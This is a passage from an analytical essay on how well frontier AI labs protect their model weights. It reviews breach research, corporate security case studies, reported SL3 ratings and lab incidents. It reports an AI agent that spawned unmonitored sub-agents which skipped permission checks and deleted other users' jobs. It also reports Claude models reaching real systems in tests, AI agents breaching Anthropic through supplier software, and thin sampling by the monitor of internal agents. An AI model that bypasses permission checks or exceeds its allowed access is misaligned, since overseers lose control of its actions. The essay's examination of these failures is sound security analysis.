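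Gandal and colleagues then used an instrumental variable, which is something that changes how many precautions a company takes but affects its incidents in no other way. They chose whether the company had fully implemented the 2017 guidance, which came out well before the incidents in the survey. As a rough illustration, companies that had fully implemented the guidance took 15.8 precautions on average and 42 percent of them had an incident, compared with 14.7 precautions and 49 percent for the rest. If the extra 1.1 precautions account for the whole 7-point difference, each precaution cuts the risk by about 6 percentage points.

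The full calculation also allows for size, industry and other things that attract attackers. The riskiest companies were large, used cloud services and sold online. For them, adopting six basic precautions, including two-factor authentication, encryption and keeping software up to date, cut the chance of an incident from 80 to 42 percent. For large companies that used cloud services, going from 13 precautions to 18 cut the chance from 81 to 58 percent.

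These effects are large, but the estimates assume that the guidance worked only through the precautions. A company that implements more than 140 pages of guidance probably has careful managers and competent security staff, who may prevent incidents in ways that the survey didn't ask about. Gandal and colleagues treat full implementation as a sign of vigilance. Some of the apparent benefit of the precautions may therefore come from these people. The survey also counted attacks that a security team had to deal with but stopped, so the figures don't measure the chance of a successful break-in.

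#### Security for show

The evidence from hospitals is less encouraging. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) followed more than 5,000 American hospitals from 2005 to 2013 and identified 938 breaches. It measured security investment by how many of ten technologies, such as firewalls and intrusion detection, each hospital used. Each additional technology was associated with about 40 percent higher odds of a breach in 2005, and the link didn't weaken over time.

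Angst and colleagues suspected that some hospitals had adopted technology mainly to look respectable (symbolic adoption), while others had built it into their daily work (substantive adoption). In the group they labelled symbolic, each extra security technology went with odds of a breach that grew about 6 percent faster every year. In the substantive group the figure was 2 percent, which could easily be chance. Even in this group, the risk levelled off after 2006 but didn't fall. The results changed little when they compared technology in one year with breaches in later years, or breaches in one year with technology in later years, so hospitals buying equipment after a breach probably don't explain everything.

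The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. A statistical model sorted the hospitals into two groups by how their risk of a breach changed over time. Angst and colleagues then interpreted the groups without visiting any hospitals to see how they used their equipment. By 2013 the model put the symbolic group's risk 38 percentage points above the other group's, but only 2 percent of all hospitals had a breach that year. If the model is right, the symbolic group can have contained no more than about one hospital in twenty. The researchers also counted a breach at a hospital chain as a breach at every hospital in the chain, so the 938 cases aren't independent.

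A frontier lab could make the same mistake with RAND's 262 controls for SL3 if it bought a system that records access to the weights but had nobody read the records. Somebody has to make each control work, which is an argument for good staff. But the hospital study didn't count security staff, so it can't show that hiring more of them would have helped.

### What companies do after a breach

Bana and colleagues used job adverts to compare how hiring changed at organisations after their first breach with how it changed over the same period at organisations that had no breach. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of lasting differences between organisations, such as size. In the six months after a breach became public, the chance that the breached organisation advertised a security job in a given month rose by 2.1 percentage points more than at organisations without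 a breach. The effect was 1.3 points in the first three months and 3.4 in the next three.

That is a small response, about two more organisations in every hundred advertising for security staff in a given month. The chance of advertising for lawyers or public relations staff rose by the same 2.1 percentage points. Organisations also looked for analysts and system administrators but not for network architects. Bana and colleagues took this as a sign that the organisations wanted to detect attacks rather than prevent them.

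Two further results make it more likely that the breaches caused the hiring. The increase was 3.6 points after hacking and card fraud, but there was no increase after the loss of paper files or laptops. Organisations also shifted from legal and public relations jobs towards security jobs when a breach attracted a lot of press coverage and online searches. They apparently feel less pressure to fix the cause of a breach that gets little attention.

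The study covers job adverts rather than hires, and it leaves out contractors and retrained staff. It also does not test whether the new staff prevented later breaches.

*The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reaction in what companies buy. It compares 102 American organisations that suffered ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with 102 others of similar size in the same industries. In 2018, before the attacks, the future victims averaged 2.43 security products and the others 2.46. By 2022, the victims averaged 6.51 and the others 5.11. The 2022 difference in number could be due to chance, but the victims' products had clearly come to cover a wider range of tasks.

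From the 2022 figures alone, a researcher might have concluded that security products didn't work, because victims had more of them than non-victims. In 2018, future victims and non-victims had almost the same number of products. This is only a hint that the number of products did little to protect anyone, because there were just 102 pairs and the database may miss some products.

### Executives, directors and central control

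Several studies have tested whether companies with technology experts in senior roles have fewer breaches, which gives some idea of how much support from senior leaders matters.

Kwon, Rees Ulmer and Wang found that companies with an IT executive in top management were less likely to have a breach between 2003 and 2008 (*The association between top management involvement and compensation and information security breaches*). A poster on an early version of the paper, *Information Risk Management and IT Executives' Structural Status in a Top Management Team*, gives a coefficient of −0.366 with a standard error of 0.215, based on 232 breaches at public companies. If the coefficient is a change in log odds, as is usual for yes-or-no outcomes, companies with such an executive had about 31 percent lower odds of a breach. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 54 percent lower to 6 percent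 higher, so the early result was fairly weak.

Kwon also reported, in a talk on the same research described by Purdue University's security research centre, CERIAS, that turnover among IT executives had no significant link with breaches. That might mean having an IT executive matters more than who fills the post, or just that the sample was too small to detect the effect of losing a good one.

Studies disagree on whether companies report more or fewer breaches when their chief executive has IT expertise. Haislip, Lim and Pinsker's *Do the Roles of the CEO and CFO Differ* examined large American companies from 2005 to 2013. It found more reported breaches where the chief executive had IT expertise, which the researchers attributed to better detection, but fewer where the chief financial officer had it, which they attributed to better prevention. A later study covering 2005 to 2017, *The Impact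 of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches*, found fewer reported breaches when either executive had IT expertise. Any of these explanations could be right, but if both more and fewer reports can count as success, reported breaches alone can't show whether expertise helps.

It helps to look at how severe breaches were, because a team that notices more intrusions should report more of them but also catch them earlier and lose less. *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance*, a 2025 study of American public companies from 2010 to 2021, found that companies with more IT graduates on their boards had fewer breaches, and had fewer records stolen and lower costs when breached. The difference was clearest for attacks that exploit human error, such as phishing. These directors didn't get their companies to spend more on IT, but they seemed to help more where the budget was already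 sufficient. However, an IT degree is a crude measure of expertise, and well-run companies may attract such directors.

*Asymmetric Learning Effects of Chief Information Officer Outside Board Appointments* comes closer to measuring one person's effect. It uses 17,227 yearly observations from 2005 to 2022 to examine what happens when a company's chief information officer (CIO), the head of its IT, joins another company's board. Breaches became less likely at the company that gained the director and more likely at the CIO's own company. The CIO still worked there, so the likely explanation is that they had less attention to give it. The increase was smaller if the CIO's company also had a chief information security officer in top management. Companies choose when to make such appointments, so something else may have changed at the same time, but the result suggests that one senior person's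 time can matter even in a large company.

Investors seem to value technology oversight too. *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* (Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues, 2018) found that share prices fell less after an outside attack if the company's board had a technology committee. This is evidence about investors' confidence, but it doesn't show whether those companies had better defences.

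Peng Huang, Henry Lucas and Che-Wei Liu studied 504 American universities over four years and found fewer breaches where a central office made the IT decisions. The effect was larger at universities with a wide mixture of systems, according to Maryland Smith Research's *How To Guard Against Cyber Attacks* (2020). The researchers attributed this partly to scarce staff, since a single department can rarely afford a security specialist, but a central office can, and it can share what it learns in one department with all the others.

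An earlier version, *IT Centralization, Security Outsourcing, and Cybersecurity Breaches* (2017), also found fewer breaches at universities that outsourced security, after correcting for universities choosing whether to outsource. That fits with organisations being able to buy competent conventional security. A frontier lab already has a central security team, so it has less to gain from centralising than a university where every department runs its own servers.

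### Four companies and their specialists

There is little statistical evidence on what happens when a strong security specialist asks for something expensive. Four well-documented cases give a better idea, although the people who described them often had reputations to protect.

#### Google and Yahoo

In January 2010 Google announced that attackers in China had broken into its network and stolen intellectual property. The campaign, known as Operation Aurora, also hit many other companies. Chinese hackers broke into Yahoo at around the same time, so the two companies make a natural comparison.

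The New York Times reported in September 2016 that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had made security a top priority. Google hired hundreds of security engineers, offered them six-figure signing bonuses and spent hundreds of millions of dollars on defences. Its engineers also redesigned how employees reached internal systems, so that access depended on who the person was and which device they were using, rather than on whether they were inside the office network. In 2018 Google said that nobody had taken over an employee's work account through phishing since it began requiring physical security keys in early 2017.

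Yahoo moved more slowly. It hired Alex Stamos, a respected security specialist, as its security chief in 2014. According to the same report, his team asked for better intrusion detection and stronger encryption of users' messages. Employees said the chief executive, Marissa Mayer, refused the team money and put off some of the defences. Her management also rejected an automatic reset of all users' passwords, fearing the inconvenience would drive people away. Yahoo replied that it had spent $10 million on encryption in early 2014 and was increasing its security budget. Stamos left for Facebook in 2015.

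Yahoo later disclosed that thieves had taken data on all three billion of its accounts in 2013, before Stamos arrived, and on at least 500 million in late 2014, while he was there. A committee of Yahoo's board found that the security team knew about the 2014 attack at the time, but that some senior executives failed to understand or act on what the team knew. Mayer lost her bonus for 2016, and Verizon cut $350 million from the price it paid for Yahoo's main business.

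Yahoo probably had the expertise to deal with the 2014 attack but wouldn't use it, and its board's own committee came to the same conclusion. But Google was also far richer than Yahoo and hired hundreds of people, while Yahoo is remembered for hiring one. Comparing the two companies therefore can't separate the effect of management's support from the effect of money and staff numbers. Even with all its spending, Google didn't stop Linwei Ding.

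#### Twitter

In July 2020 a group that included teenagers tricked Twitter employees into giving them access, then took over the accounts of Barack Obama, Elon Musk and others. Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, then hired Peiter Zatko, a famous hacker known as Mudge, to improve security. Zatko started in November 2020, and Twitter fired him in January 2022, soon after Dorsey left.

Zatko told a Senate committee in September 2022 that thousands of Twitter employees had far more access to systems and data than they needed. He said the company recorded too little of what they did to find foreign agents on its staff. He wanted tighter limits on access and better records, but said executives put growth and profit first and misled the board about the problems. Twitter said it had fired him for poor performance and weak leadership, and that his account was inaccurate.

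Nobody has settled that dispute in public. Musk bought the company in October 2022 and replaced its management, so nobody could see whether Zatko's plans would have worked. The case shows that fame and a chief executive's personal backing can be of little help to a security chief once that executive leaves.

#### Microsoft

Microsoft has long employed many security experts. One of them, Andrew Harris, told ProPublica in 2024 that he had warned colleagues for years about a weakness in a Microsoft login product, and that they resisted fixing it partly because admitting the problem might have cost the company government business. After his warnings, Russian hackers exploited the weakness in the SolarWinds attacks, which came to light in December 2020.

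In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major incidents, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. The panel asked the chief executive and board to take direct charge of reform and to consider delaying new features until security had improved.

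Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. The company tied part of its senior executives' pay to security, and in September 2024 it said that the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on the reforms. It had found these workers within a few months, mostly by reassigning its own engineers. But in July 2025 Chinese hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into many organisations. Large companies have a lot of old software, which takes a long time to repair even after security becomes a priority.

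### How far the evidence applies to AI labs

The evidence on basic precautions probably carries over best to AI labs. Their employees use passwords, laptops and cloud services much as other organisations' employees do, so two-factor authentication should help them too. The evidence becomes less useful as the attacker gets more capable. Many of the breaches in these studies involved ordinary criminals or lost devices, and a precaution that halves incidents at an Israeli retailer may do nothing against a state willing to spend years on one target.

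The harm from a breach also differs. A company can reset stolen passwords and compensate its customers, but a lab can't recall stolen weights. Most of the studies count breaches, but a lab could have many small ones, as large companies do, without losing anything important, or very few and still have its weights stolen.

Companies that rush to sell a product probably have conflicts like those at Yahoo and Microsoft, where some employees understood a danger before the people in charge acted on it. Hiring another expert who understood it equally well might have changed little, unless they were more persuasive or more senior. Public pressure seems to have influenced Microsoft more than its own specialists did, which is consistent with what Bana and colleagues found about publicised breaches. A lab would face much less of that pressure if its model weights were stolen and the public didn't find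 out.

None of the studies recorded why security staff took their jobs, so they don't directly test whether motive matters. The individual cases offer a little evidence. Stamos and Zatko both seem to have cared a lot about protecting users, but neither got reluctant managers to do everything he wanted. Zatko's commitment may have mattered more after he lost his job, because he took what he knew to regulators and Congress. That could have helped the public, though it came too late to make Twitter more secure under his former managers.

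## How well do the leading labs protect their models today?

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders but not leading state hackers. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters couldn't verify the story, according to Daily Sabah. Press accounts don't identify the assessors, so it's unclear whether they tested the labs' defences or only read about them.

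Brianna Rosen, the former White House official who has studied both companies, made the same judgment under her own name, telling the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", The Free Press Journal reports. Rosen may have relied on the same assessments, so her view doesn't necessarily confirm them. But neither company disputed the rating in the replies that Proto Thema describes. Anthropic said countering advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment, and OpenAI said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. The Israeli news site Ynet notes that the Financial Times offered no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

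"Just below SL3" could mean that a lab has a dozen minor controls left to finish or, much worse, that it lacks one important control.

The labs have probably improved since May 2024, when RAND listed seven measures that they should adopt first:

- keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems
- letting fewer people reach them
- making it harder to copy weights out through the interfaces that staff and customers use
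- paying outsiders to attack the lab's systems
- building several layers of defence, in case one fails
- running an insider-threat programme
- using confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip processes it

None of these was in wide use at the time, although RAND thought labs could adopt them all within a year.

### Anthropic's own account

Anthropic has published more about its defences than its rivals have. Its second risk report, from August 14, 2026, is 186 pages long and includes an appendix on model weights. Anthropic protects its weights to AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a standard from its own safety policy, not from RAND. It designed the protections to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the report, the protections don't cover sophisticated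 insiders, or states that combine several unknown software flaws in one attack.

Anthropic added that no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers. This is mainly an admission about Anthropic, which knows its own defences far better than its rivals'. The gap in defences against insiders may also help explain a rating below SL3, since RAND intends SL3 to stop insiders.

The blog lists ten controls. Two people must approve any access to the weights, and staff need a hardware key and an authorised device. Staff with privileged access to the cloud systems must log in again every hour. Other controls limit how fast data can leave, divide up the network, restrict where in the cloud data may sit, and reject sensitive commands from unapproved locations. Anthropic also lets its computers run only approved programs and monitors its systems centrally for unusual activity. Confidential computing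 isn't on the list. Six of the ten controls have caveats, but Anthropic redacted the caveats and didn't say which controls they apply to.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from earlier in 2026, points out that two of the controls go some way towards SL4. Allowing only approved programs to run is an SL4 measure. Limiting outgoing data would be another if hardware enforced the limit, but Anthropic enforces it in the network. A lab can therefore meet parts of SL4 without having met all of SL3.

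Anthropic expects protecting its models to get harder. It keeps adding computing power from suppliers whose security varies. Its models are improving faster than its defences, so the attackers who want them are becoming more capable too. Tighter restrictions on legitimate customers also make theft more attractive to anyone who wants a model without safeguards.

Anthropic had already begun a large company-wide effort to catch up, which its security team started in April 2026. It took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). They and their colleagues cut the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems holding weights or customer data. They also set the computing clusters to block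 all outgoing traffic by default and required internal services to prove their identity to each other. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. The rating reported in December might predate some of this work, since nobody has said when the assessment took place.

In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of important security improvements by July 1, 2027. Anthropic redacted the public version, partly to avoid revealing its current protections to attackers, but it gives every full-time employee the full version. This lets staff hold the company to its promises, but it also gives the details to any spy among them, and sophisticated insiders are among the threats Anthropic says it can't yet stop.

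The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected to leaving states out of scope, partly because he thought the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad. Anthropic uses this unreleased model internally and considers it somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, then its strongest released model.

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to the weights by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic counts an attack as successful if somebody gathers about 10,000 transcripts or more and gets a real improvement in coding, hacking or biology. To make the transcripts less useful, it shows users only summaries of the model's reasoning and has a smaller model paraphrase much of what the main model writes between steps. Test models that Anthropic trained on the altered transcripts gained clearly less in coding and hacking,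 but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The reported ratings cover only OpenAI and Anthropic, and there is much less public evidence about the other labs. Google DeepMind recommends SL4 for the whole field, but that doesn't show how secure its own systems are.

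According to Constantin, Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. This should reduce leaks through conversation, but a thief might still reach the servers that store the weights remotely. The best-known leak of model weights also came from Meta. In March 2023, soon after Meta began sharing the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, somebody posted them online. The leak required no break-in, and Meta published the weights of the next version.

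xAI wrote in its 2025 risk management framework that its security could stop a motivated thief who wasn't working for a state. That level of security resembles SL3, but the claim is the company's own judgment and is more than a year old. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of taking confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI.

### Five known incidents

#### OpenAI's staff forum, 2023

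In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology. The New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the hacker had read a forum where employees discussed their latest work but hadn't reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and board about the breach in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. An OpenAI researcher then sent the board a memo about the company's security.

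The public accounts leave out who noticed the hacker and how the hacker got in, so it's hard to know what would have prevented the break-in. Better login controls are a reasonable guess. OpenAI could also have limited the loss by letting each employee read only the discussions their work required. That would have been unpopular with researchers, who learn a lot from each other's projects.

#### Linwei Ding at Google

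Ding took documents about Google's AI chips and supercomputers but no model weights, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. According to the 2024 indictment, he pasted material from Google's files into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Google noticed a further upload in December 2023, about seven months after he had finished most of the copying.

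Insider-risk staff might have caught Ding sooner by looking for large or unusual uploads to personal accounts, but they can't expect to catch everyone. Brandon Pugh, a policy director at the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Axios that such theft was hard to catch "short of having a camera that is always watching employees". John Carlin, the former Justice Department official, recommended starting with a list of the company's secret data and everyone who has access to it.

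#### Mythos Preview, April 2026

In April 2026 an outsider tipped Anthropic off that people were using its models without permission. A few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. The key worked for several weeks. For about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. The contractors didn't get the model's weights, customers' data or access to Anthropic's core networks.

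This is probably the same episode that *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release to chosen partners.

Testing the platform for flaws, or issuing a key that worked only for the contractors' assigned tasks, might have prevented the misuse. Better vetting would have helped too. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 somebody with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, most likely testing models for weaknesses. About 50,000 people had access through such vendors. For eleven months the biology filters didn't run on any of their conversations, because a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the record of what they would have flagged. When Anthropic reviewed the transcripts, it found no clearly worrying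 misuse.

Anthropic also leaked information by accident twice in March 2026. A misconfigured website system revealed Mythos Preview early, and the company published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. A routine check before publication should catch errors like these.

#### The recording device at OpenAI, September 2026

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI's search team found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference-room television, according to Mint's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer it suspected, Abdulrahman Alfozan, had improperly taken model weights, source code or customer data. Mediafax's *FBI a arrestat un angajat OpenAI* reports that OpenAI also said Alfozan planned to hide more devices elsewhere in the building.

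The room had no camera when somebody installed the recorder. According to the FBI complaint, nearby cameras had shown Alfozan close to the room about six times in September, although he was not authorized to use it. OpenAI then put a camera in the room and filmed him going in and looking behind the television. The complaint also describes him repeatedly looking up meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars.

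Alfozan first appeared in court in October, charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. The complaint doesn't explain what he might have wanted to do with the recordings. OpenAI discovered the device within days, so its physical security worked fairly well. A locked door or a camera in the room might have prevented anyone from planting it. Insider-risk staff might also have prevented it if they had connected an employee's visits to a restricted area with his interest in meeting rooms, though many innocent people look up meeting rooms.

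#### Cathedral's test of Anthropic, October 2026

Cathedral, a startup that works on hacking and defence for the US military and government, got into Anthropic's business systems in October 2026 and reported its findings through Anthropic's bug bounty programme. Its researchers had tried to break in for a few days and failed. They then used AI agents, which got in through flaws in third-party business software in under 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

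The agents read internal messages, meeting transcripts and details of salaries and job offers. They also accessed contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners, but no source code or model weights. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done.

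Cathedral sells this kind of work, so it benefits from an impressive story. Its account also doesn't show that the agents were better than its people, since the agents may have built on several days of human effort. But Anthropic confirmed the most important part, that somebody had got into Anthropic's systems through a supplier's software. Staff who check suppliers and limit what suppliers' software can reach would have been the most useful here. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told TechRadar that a company can't be more secure than its weakest supplier, however good its own engineers. That goes a little too far, because Anthropic's internal barriers may have kept the agents away from the weights.

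### Why public incidents are a weak measure

As far as the public knows, nobody got a frontier lab's model weights in any of the five incidents. But a more careful theft might never have become public. OpenAI found the recorder in a search, while Anthropic discovered the contractors only through a tip, Google missed most of Ding's copying as it happened, and Cathedral, which wanted a bounty, reported itself. A state that had copied weights would probably be better at hiding than the people in these cases, and would have good reason to keep quiet.

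Anthropic's risk report describes another example of the problem, in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of some old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks and that nobody was monitoring. Anthropic found out only because one of them deleted a large number of other people's jobs. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record that would confirm this. A theft could be harder to notice than these deletions, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

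Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents also had large gaps. The company used AI to review the agents' activity, but it reviewed only a small sample of some kinds of traffic. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company sampled 0.2 percent of the traffic in which the models' attacks on real systems occurred that summer. At that rate, a monitor that picks requests independently has about an 18 percent chance of examining at least one of 100 suspicious requests. Anthropic has since extended monitoring to most of its internal use of agents.

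Records help find problems only if someone reviews them. In July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had reached real systems during tests. It found them in a review of 141,006 test runs, which it began only after a similar disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to look. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Rep. Casar asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that there were no other cases. Anthropic had said that the failure of its biology filters made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about.

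Counting incidents would also penalise a lab for being open. Anthropic accounts for two of the five cases and most of the smaller lapses, but it chose to publish many of those, while OpenAI kept the 2023 intrusion from the public for more than a year. Mowshowitz found several of Anthropic's disclosures alarming, but his opinion of the company improved modestly because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and less willingness to admit them. That seems fair, as long as Anthropic isn't withholding its worst incidents.

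Deliberate tests are better evidence, because the testers know what they tried as well as what worked. In early 2026, a member of METR spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic said that none was as severe as those it already knew about. That is limited reassurance, because it means the company already knew of worse ones.

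## Is a lack of people what holds lab security back?

If the reported assessments are right, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has got beyond SL3. They may lack the specialists to go further, but their leaders may also be unwilling to slow research, or their security staff may lack money or authority. The labs may also need technology that doesn't exist yet, or help that only governments can give.

The remedy depends on the cause, since a lab that ignores ten good experts won't become much safer by hiring an eleventh. Each explanation also predicts something different:

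| Main constraint | What outsiders would expect to see |
|---|---|
| People | Approved security projects wait for months because nobody can do them |
| Willingness to slow research | Labs put off known measures that annoy researchers, then adopt them quickly when leaders change their minds |
| Budget | Labs turn down good candidates or equipment because of the price |
| Authority | Security staff ask for changes, and other departments overrule them |
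| Technology | Labs finish everything that is possible today and still fall short |
| Government help | Labs lack things that money can't buy, such as classified intelligence |

Security experts blamed the labs' weak defences on financial cost, the need to stay competitive and a lack of government involvement, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*. A shortage of staff isn't on that list, though the experts may have taken it for granted.

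### Anthropic's delay

The most informative recent case is Anthropic's decision to postpone its next model. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, announced in a late November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first main stage of training, from November to January. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes him as saying the delay was "primarily in order to give us time" to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

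Ynet reports that an Anthropic spokesperson later said the company had moved dozens of employees to security work. Amodei's essay described a wider group. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical employees had moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards combined, mainly from the teams responsible for pretraining, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and running finished models. Anthropic was moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical leaders. The public accounts don't give the number of these people who work on security.

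The spokesperson also mentioned strict limits on the computers used for development. Amodei described highly restricted computing clusters for training and running the most sensitive models. Anthropic plans to move more of its research into similar clusters to protect its algorithmic secrets.

Anthropic staffed this work by reassigning well over a hundred of its own people, much as Microsoft did when it moved engineers to security. It didn't have to recruit first, so a lack of people was not the main obstacle. If 150 of the reassigned staff spent the six weeks on security, that would be about 17 years of work, more than even an outstanding recruit is likely to do at one company. Anthropic could have reassigned them earlier, but its leaders had other priorities.

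Reassigning engineers to security works much better for some jobs than for others. An engineer from the pretraining team can fix flaws, rewrite a service or move experiments to a locked-down cluster, but couldn't learn to catch a spy in six weeks. Only experienced security staff can decide what a hundred newcomers should do and check that they have done it properly, so adding many helpers at once may make the experienced staff busier.

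Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that AI was uncovering flaws on this scale across the industry. The total doesn't show how serious the issues were, but it suggests that Anthropic could do a lot of routine repair once it decided to.

This is all Anthropic's own account, from an essay that argued for regulation and appeared soon after the company sold shares to the public. The delay was also partly for alignment. The account is good evidence that priorities affect how many people work on security, but it doesn't show that the security work succeeded.

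### What security costs in research speed

Brianna Rosen, the former White House official, told the Financial Times that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling supply chains more tightly and restricting what employees can access. She expected these measures to make models improve more slowly and to have a real economic cost.

Isolation slows research because researchers constantly move things around. On an ordinary system they can download a piece of software in seconds or borrow a colleague's code. On an isolated one, somebody has to inspect each item before it goes in. If a researcher needs five such items a week and loses two hours waiting for each, a quarter of a 40-hour week is gone. (These numbers are invented.)

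Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, said more bluntly that the labs "could do a lot more" and that somebody should require them to, The Free Press Journal reports. If she is right, the labs are leaving feasible measures undone, as one would expect if they were unwilling to accept the tradeoffs.

OpenAI's strict separation of projects has frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*. By July 2025, teams couldn't share code or data, or even discuss their projects with each other, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). OpenAI had also introduced fingerprint scans, blocked internet connections by default and physically disconnected parts of its systems from outside networks.

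OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reports that OpenAI had been strengthening its security since 2024, and did so faster after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI seems to have become more willing to improve security, because the faster work followed a commercial shock. But Dane Stuckey had become OpenAI's security chief only three months before DeepSeek's release, so having a new expert may also have contributed.

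Amodei wrote in his essay that only a few months usually separate the leading American labs, and that Chinese labs seldom trail them by more than six to 12 months. A six-week delay is therefore about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, or between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over a Chinese one. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six weeks now brings about as much progress as 12 weeks did then. The real loss is probably smaller, because researchers can keep working on other things during the delay.

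Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei published the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A share price can move for many reasons in one day, but leaders who fear that any delay will frighten shareholders have at least one counterexample.

Many employees would accept some delay. In July 2026, staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other labs signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Its central point was that society may need "the option to buy time" to address risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight (Reece, 2026). It had 1,134 signatories on July 28, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy saved by akrolsmir (2026). They were asking for an option to slow down rather than an immediate pause, and security was only one of their reasons.

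### Budget and authority

Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares. The hypothetical $1 billion security programme from the earlier example of a lab's incentives would take little more than 1 percent of that, so the company can afford security salaries. When experts cite financial cost, they may mean slower research or a specially isolated data centre more than wages. A lack of budget is also hard to separate from a lack of willingness, because a lab with billions of dollars that won't pay for a precaution has usually decided that something else matters more.

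There is less evidence about whether security staff have enough authority. Yahoo and Microsoft show that a company can employ people who understand a danger and still not act on their advice, but few such disputes at AI labs have become public. In early 2025 Anthropic announced an executive risk council, an in-house security team and several levels of clearance for employees, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices*. The council gives security staff somewhere to take a disagreement, but Anthropic hasn't published how often they win.

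OpenAI is a more puzzling case. In 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the company had let go some members of its insider-risk team, which guards secrets such as model weights. Zafar writes in *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* that OpenAI confirmed this and said it was adapting to a wider range of threats as it grew. Zafar doesn't say how many people were let go or what their specialities were.

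A company desperate for insider-risk staff would be unlikely to dismiss good ones. OpenAI may have cared less about the work than it claimed, or it may have had the wrong people for the threats it now expected. The second explanation fits later events better, since OpenAI's counterintelligence positions more than doubled in 2026. If it is right, the shortage was of particular skills, and OpenAI's decision to dismiss staff made it worse for a while.

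### What the labs have promised

A lab's safety policies show how much security it has been willing to commit to. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). If Anthropic couldn't put the required measures in place before its models reached the next level of capability, it would pause. Two later changes weakened the policy's security commitments.

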